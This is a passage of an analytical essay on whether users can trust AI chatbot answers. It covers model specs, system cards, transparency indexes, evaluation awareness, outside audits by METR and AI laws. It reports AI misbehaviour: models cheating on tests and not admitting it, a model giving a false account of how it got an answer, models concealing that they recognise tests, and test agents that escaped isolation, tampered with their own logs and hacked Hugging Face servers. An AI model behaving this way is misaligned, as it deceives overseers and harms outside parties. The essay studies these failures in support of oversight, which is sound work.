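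Regulators have good reason to reward disclosure, because trusting a company less after it admits a failure could teach companies to keep quiet. But Nora has to decide whether to believe the next answer, and for that she needs to know whether the repair worked. xAI's record is not encouraging. It tightened its review in May and had a worse failure in July, and the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that X was investigating Grok again the following March. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy addresses the right fault, but it doesn't show whether the repair worked.

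### Stated aims and measured results

Developers now write at length about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic presents *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) as a description of its "intentions" for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude. It uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority, with which any other training or instruction should be consistent.

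OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, the guidelines that already discouraged sycophancy in 2025. OpenAI reorganized it in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that under the new version a user may explicitly ask for a particular slant, but the model should not adopt one on a guess that she wants to hear it, which is almost exactly what went wrong with GPT-4o. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is broadly similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about hard cases.

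These documents are useful to a listener mainly because they give her something to hold the company to. If a company publishes a rule against slanting answers and then slants them, an employee or journalist can show that it broke its word. But OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the April update, so having a rule is poor evidence that a model follows it, and somebody has to measure the model's behaviour to find out.

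Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured sycophancy, deception and eight other failures in small open models and tried to reduce them. They left the research to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on one processor and building on whatever scored best. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

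share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents' main score combined these shares over three to five tests, using a geometric mean so that a method had to improve on all of them.

The study defines sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. In the model Qwen3.5-2B, the best method for reducing sycophancy closed 26.4% of the gap to a perfect score. On a single test, that would be like raising the share of good answers from 40% to about 56%. Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

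Results were much better for deception, in which a model under pressure says something it "privately knows to be false". The researchers compare the model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for a different answer. This comparison is a workable substitute for Fricker's sincerity condition because it doesn't require deciding whether a model really has beliefs. The winning method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, and trained the model to affirm the true statement and correct the false one. It closed 82% of the gap in the model Gemma-2-2B. Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, against 20% for proposals by six experienced human researchers, who had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

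The best-scoring methods also beat the original models on a test that the agents had never seen, for all ten failures. This is real progress, and it shows that a developer can measure sycophancy and work on reducing it. But the study also gives good reasons not to take a high score at face value. In open-ended conversations, another AI invented new ways to tempt the model into deception, and a judge rated the model's worst moment from 1 to 10. The winning method for reducing deception lowered the average only from 7.5 to about 5.7. When agents worked against just one test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, they closed 71% of the gap on that test, but gained only 2% on one related test and lost 12% on another. OpenAI's trial users had shown the same problem on a larger scale, since a model can get much better at what its developer scores without improving at what the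 score was supposed to represent.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI agents could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters because an OpenAI update meant to improve other things weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It would help Nora to know how often the chatbot version she is using today abandons a correct answer about medicines when the user disagrees.

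## What developers disclose: the 2025 Transparency Index and system cards

The company behind Nora's chatbot could measure and publish how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer. Such disclosure is the simplest of the three proposals for making trust in a developer reasonable. It can help Nora only if developers publish a lot about their models and the information is relevant to the answers she wants to believe.

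### How the Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measured how much 13 companies had published about their leading foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. A company gets one point for each of 100 items on which it has disclosed enough. The items include 34 on what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, including its tests, and 36 on what happens after release.

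Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. They then sent each company its scores so it could correct mistakes or publish more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the information from public documents, with some help from an AI agent.

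The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The table shows the share of items that some of the best-known companies satisfied on six topics.

| Topic | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
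| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 31% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Capabilities | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Rules for users | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 69% |

Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between the two editions, so the drop from 58 does not by itself show that developers became more secretive. Another 55 items were new, and the researchers reworked the rest, often to make them stricter.

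The list of companies changed too. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the four newcomers' scores as 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so excluding the newcomers removes roughly half of the 17-point gap. The comparison is still rough because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, five of which the 2025 edition left out.

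Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The Index team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition yet.

### Training data

Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned no points on the items about the properties of their training data. These items cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the company describes it well enough for someone to reproduce it. OpenAI satisfied one of the 12 items on how it acquired its data. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed data from, although journalists have reported many such deals.

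Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. That seems likely, since a list of sources would help anyone looking for grounds to sue, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. But IBM satisfied every item on data, which suggests a company can disclose much more if it wants to.

The disclosures might not help Nora much. The Index calls for the five largest sources of each kind of data and the overall mix of subjects. A company could meet the second criterion by stating that 3% of its text is medical, and Nora would still not know whether the model was trained on anything about her two medicines together. Giving outside researchers access to the data would help more, because they could search it for documents that mention both.

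The most useful missing fact is probably how much the training data overlaps with the developer's test questions, which none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 medical test questions right, and the company advertises 90% accuracy. If 200 of the questions were in the training data and the model got 196 of those right, it got 254 of the other 300 right, or about 85%. The organisers of the protein contest avoided this problem by using unpublished structures. A reader of a chatbot's test results usually cannot tell whether the developer avoided it.

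### What a reader can infer from a system card

Developers publish much of what they disclose about their tests in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is about 210 pages long. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has vetted.

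Anthropic briefly describes the training data as a private mix of text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. It adds that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026 and that the quality of its answers varies by language. Nora can infer that the model would have to look up a drug warning that a regulator issued in August, and that she should probably be more careful if she is writing in a language with relatively few speakers. But she can't find out how well the data covers medicines.

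Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so a reader also has to consider whether it reported them fairly. The card includes much that a less candid company would have left out. For example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, which outsiders would have been unlikely to discover.

Anthropic also had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The model rated the draft accurate and unusually candid, but criticised it for not separately describing two incidents related to one that it did report. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but the review adds little independent support because the reviewer was its own product. Anthropic also found that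 Mythos 5.1 grades work slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote it.

### Harmless answers and true ones

Most of the card has little to do with whether the model's answers are true. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it evades restrictions on its own behaviour. About five pages cover honesty and invented facts, and one or two cover healthcare.

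The trouble this company takes over weapons is some evidence that it is diligent in general and takes trouble over medical facts too, but that evidence is about as weak as Nora's earlier thought that a careless company would have faced lawsuits. Safety and accuracy can even conflict. A developer can make a chatbot safer by having it refuse more questions, but some of the answers it withholds will be true and useful.

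Some results do bear on belief, and the most direct concern factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. Compared with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Suppose the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. If a model gives *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the chance that a given answer is right is:

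*c*/(*c* + *w*) = 1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/(2(*c* + *w*))

If two models have the same positive net score (right answers minus wrong ones), the one that answers more questions is less likely to be right when it answers. In an invented example, an older model answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right and 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 91 and gets 65 right and 26 wrong. The net score barely changes, from 40 to 39, but the share of answers that are right falls from 75% to 71%. A listener therefore has slightly less reason to believe any given answer from the newer model, even though it gets more questions right overall.

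An outside test found a similar pattern in an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could admit ignorance.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It was more likely to follow a system prompt that instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. This matters to anyone using a shop's chatbot, since the shop writes the system prompt. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity also found signs of what Anthropic calls "knowing fabrication", as they had in earlier models.

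Other tests concern what models tell users about their own work. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an experiment in which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. When the researchers asked about it, the models admitted doing something wrong less than half the time.

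Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a subtler case, involving an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it was not supposed to read. It then reported a margin of error that was narrow but not suspiciously so, as if it had estimated the number. This gave a false account of where the answer came from, though the answer itself may have been right, and people often rely on such accounts when deciding whether to believe an answer. If a chatbot tells Nora that it has checked the official leaflet, she would do better to open the leaflet than to ask the chatbot whether it really checked.

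### Evaluation awareness

All these results come from tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects what a model does.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that the company's researchers looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test, and another model then judged whether this had affected a specific choice. The judge thought it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

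If drivers can see speed cameras, the photographs reveal very little about how fast they drive elsewhere. Tests that a model can recognize may have the same problem. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of whether its model lies under pressure and finds no lies. By the same calculation as for Utah's prescriptions, the upper 95% bound on the rate of lying is about 0.3%, provided the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use. If the model treated 960 of the runs as likely tests, and never treats ordinary use that way, only the other 40 runs resemble ordinary use. Finding no lies in 40 runs gives an upper bound of about 7%, more than 20 times as high.

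That is a cautious bound, not an estimate of how often the model lies. A model might behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do. Developers can also make their tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases some tests on real internal transcripts, but the company admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it can detect.

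Researchers cannot count on a model's output to show whether it has recognized an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening.

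Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an AISI cybersecurity test from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. When they recreated the situation, the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought nothing was real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspected a test, because the suspicion might explain it.

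Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for Nora's question than for most safety tests. A question about two medicines looks much the same in a test as in a conversation, and a model has no obvious reason to answer it differently. It might take more care when it expects to be graded, in which case its test scores would somewhat overstate how well it usually answers. Evaluation awareness most undermines results about honesty under pressure, which are the closest thing a system card has to evidence of sincerity.

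### Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports and, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, oversaw the reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI tends to release a system and then strengthen its safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson thinks advanced AI needs precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

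Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes a man whose job was to explain the test results to the public. He demanded new science to ensure that more capable models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking". This more or less describes the problem of evaluation awareness.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, on 28 September. Its head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. After the sycophancy episode in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release, and it seems to have kept that promise here.

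According to these outlets, Robinson says OpenAI is not careful enough, but he does not accuse it of publishing false reports. In Fricker's terms, he questions its competence more than its sincerity. A reader could therefore accept the figures in OpenAI's system cards and still doubt that the company spent enough time looking for the right problems. Robinson's criticism should be taken seriously because he knows how OpenAI produces its reports and gave up a senior job before criticising it. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but that is little reason to think he is wrong.

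### O'Neill and Nguyen on transparency

Developers could publish far more than they do now. In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that greater openness does not necessarily lead people to trust the right institutions. Publication reduces secrecy, but she thinks deception damages trust more, and deceivers can publish as much as anyone else. A mass of information that people cannot sort or check does not help them tell who is trustworthy. Officials who know the public will read what they write may also write more evasively. O'Neill thinks people need information they can assess, for instance by asking questions and following up the answers.

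A 210-page system card is hard for an ordinary user to assess. The Index's old rules also gave credit for empty disclosures. A company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", which is one reason the researchers made the items stricter.

The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes the worry further in his 2022 paper *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate. Nguyen argues that if they have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons the public will accept, which makes the disclosure deceptive, or do only what they can justify to outsiders, which makes their work worse.

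OpenAI similarly overrode expert judgement when it released its sycophantic update, trusting encouraging numbers over its own testers' impressions. Nobody has suggested that it did so for publicity, but companies would probably make this mistake more often if they had to justify every release with figures that outsiders could follow.

Nguyen accepts that public scrutiny protects against corruption and bias, but weighs this benefit against the damage scrutiny does to expert work. Disclosing facts about training data seems to do little damage, because a company can publish the size, languages and sources of its data without translating anyone's subtle judgement into public language. Scrutiny does more damage when it applies to decisions about whether a model is ready for release.

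### Experts who read on other people's behalf

Lay users don't have to read the disclosures themselves, which is a good answer to O'Neill's point about unmanageable information. Hardly any patients read clinical trial reports, but patients benefit because pharmacologists read them. System cards have also attracted expert readers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains Anthropic's September card to a broader audience.

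thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, does the same for the November card and disputes part of it. thezvi tentatively accepts Anthropic's view that the risk from misalignment is low, but rejects its decision that the model had not crossed a threshold to do with automated AI research. A few days earlier, the outside evaluator METR had estimated that such research was going about 1.9 times as fast inside Anthropic because of AI. Goldman's novice can use public disagreements of this kind, because she can see whether the company has an answer. cheema's essay is useful in another way, since it takes some expertise to notice that a long report leaves out an important number.

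These readers can give Nora only limited help because they mostly cannot check the figures. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only two published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat those tests. Only IBM published the equivalent material for risk tests. An expert can find gaps and contradictions in a system card, but still has to take the company's word for the results unless outsiders can run their own tests.

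Expert readers also read selectively. thezvi and cheema, like the cards themselves, focus mainly on dangerous capabilities and misconduct. A pharmacologist who wants to know how often the model is wrong about medicines could help Nora most, but would find little to work with in a page or two on healthcare. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* suggests that anyone who finds the subject confusing ask Fable, Opus or Sol, which are all AI models, the first two made by Anthropic.

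## Outside investigators and auditors: the Hugging Face breach of 2026

A pharmacologist who reads a system card on Nora's behalf still has to take the company's word for the results. An outside body with access to the company's records could check them, much as an examining board checks a pharmacist. At the end of July 2026, after its models had broken into another company's computers, OpenAI began giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models.

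### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The tests used agents, copies of a model that work through a long task unsupervised. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they left one another messages on a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

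The breach happened partly because the test was flawed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Most found the right answer that way but, judging by their written reasoning, assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the attack could not have improved their results.

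Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company linked it to the intrusion the next day and said publicly on 21 July that its models were involved.

### What OpenAI and METR reported

OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. OpenAI admitted several things that outsiders would have struggled to discover. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related failure in early July did not know what this meant. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

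METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is narrower but more detailed. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

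At first OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. An investigator who sees only what the company selects is not much better off than a reader of a system card. METR pointed out the gap in a draft, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI also supplied the messages, but to fool this check it would have had to doctor two large sets of records consistently.

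METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 figure with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible. METR also found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% tampered with them in small trials. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

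The two accounts mostly agree where they overlap, but they emphasize different things. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part and says some ethical boundaries held. METR reports that 533 agents were already established on the board when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could easily have overestimated how common refusal was.

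This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate inquiries would provide, because METR worked from OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. Hugging Face, a more independent source, reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read show the agents losing access at that time.

OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour. Readers must rely mostly on the company's own account of those matters, although the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security firm CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

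OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also cut some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from the cuts it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### An opaque model among the investigators

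The three investigators could not read everything themselves because many of the transcripts were very long, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that produced well over a thousand pages for them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and suspects that some of Sol's summaries were too charitable to them. In one case, Sol did not state explicitly that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

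Some of METR's findings rest on an opaque model, even though a reader may turn to METR to avoid relying on one. She is still in a better position than Nora, because the investigators checked samples of Sol's work by hand and caught several mistakes, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They also told readers which parts of the work to trust less.

### Ajeya Cotra on evidence transparency

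Ajeya Cotra was one of the METR investigators. A month after the report, she argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks the public first needs far more concrete evidence about what the models do and how well the companies control them.

Cotra wants outside investigators to practise evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then reach their own view on hard scientific questions instead of trusting the investigators' judgement. In Fricker's terms, they could check much of the investigators' competence but would still have to trust the investigators' sincerity.

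Cotra expects this to help competing companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. It would also bring in scientists outside the industry, who could suffer from a disaster but have less to gain from moving fast. Most importantly for a listener, outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough, and a company can get away with inviting a friendly evaluator.

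Cotra admits that perfect transparency isn't possible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face report but not its code or the instructions it gave to Sol. She still says that a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That seems a little optimistic, because somebody had to choose which passages to quote from 1,300 transcripts, and choosing evidence well takes judgement.

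Nora won't read the report either. Evidence transparency helps her only if specialists read the evidence and she can find out whether they broadly agree with the evaluator. Goldman recommends that novices consider this kind of agreement, which is stronger evidence when the specialists have seen what the evaluator's conclusion is based on, not just the conclusion.

### Anthropic's redactions

This ideal was harder to meet in METR's next large investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic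 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Anthropic's combined score from many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence the public cannot see. METR concedes in its summary that the report does not achieve evidence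 transparency and leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

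That reason is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report. A public body that could read everything in confidence could check METR's judgement without giving rivals anything useful. Ordinary readers would then have a second institution to trust, one that didn't need Anthropic's invitation.

### The private and public versions of a report

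METR's access did reveal something that no outside reader could have found. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

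METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed little catastrophic risk in July. But METR thinks the company may already have crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's public statement was not false, because 1.97 is less than two, but it understated how close the company thought it was and how unsure it felt. A company can meet Fricker's sincerity condition while leaving out its doubts. An evaluator who can compare the private and public versions can catch this, so this comparison is better evidence about a developer's candour than anything in a system card.

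METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access, including for flaws that a friendly evaluator would probably overlook. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a small staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Weak science, short visits and conflicts of interest

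Evaluators raise serious objections to their own work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure that results reveal much beyond the particular settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. If she is right, an honest evaluator with full access could still be wrong, and publishing the evidence would mainly show others how weak it was.

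Evaluators also depend on the companies for time and access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

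That power extends to publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports better terms from October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can still require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish.

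Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. METR takes no payment from the companies and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, relies on donations. But it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone, and has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

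METR also says that, while writing the Hugging Face report, its staff knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers should expect such reports to be worded too gently.

### What a favourable report is worth

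Some invented numbers show why the choice of evaluator matters. Suppose a listener thinks it 70% likely that a company's safeguards are sound. A strict evaluator approves sound safeguards 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. After its approval, her estimate should rise to:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%

A friendly evaluator might approve sound safeguards 95% of the time and unsound ones 80% of the time. Its approval should raise her estimate only to about 73%, so she learns almost nothing from it. If she can't tell which kind of evaluator the company invited, she can't know how much its approval should change her estimate.

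A veto causes a different problem. Suppose the company uses a single strict evaluator and suppresses every unfavourable report. A published approval should still raise a listener's confidence from 70% to 87.5%. But after an unfavourable review, a listener who doesn't know that a review took place will stay at 70%. If she knew about the review and saw no report, she should drop to 25%. The company can also quietly commission two strict evaluators and publish whichever approves. If their mistakes are independent, one published approval should then raise her confidence to only about 82%.

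Just knowing in advance that a review is under way, and who is conducting it, therefore helps listeners. The right to disclose that a company has redacted METR's report is valuable for the same reason, because it means listeners can learn that something was left out.

### What the law adds

Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. So far, most laws on advanced AI models require disclosure instead.

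California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

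From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has gone furthest towards what Kokotajlo wants. Its SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. A company will find it harder to hide a bad audit when everyone expects one each year, though much will depend on who chooses the auditors and how much they may publish.

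The European Union has stronger powers but no general requirement for outside audits. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluators appointed by the Commission do not need to stay on good terms with the company. These powers may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers think an exemption for research puts tests of such models outside the Commission's powers.

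In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that the document signalled there would be no government regulation for now. A company that breaks the pledge may be embarrassed, but it doesn't face the financial penalties it could face for breaking SB 53.

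The voluntary approach has nevertheless produced the deepest access so far. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required Anthropic to let in six METR employees, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. But a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, and it is most likely to do so when the findings are bad.

### Audits and the truth of answers

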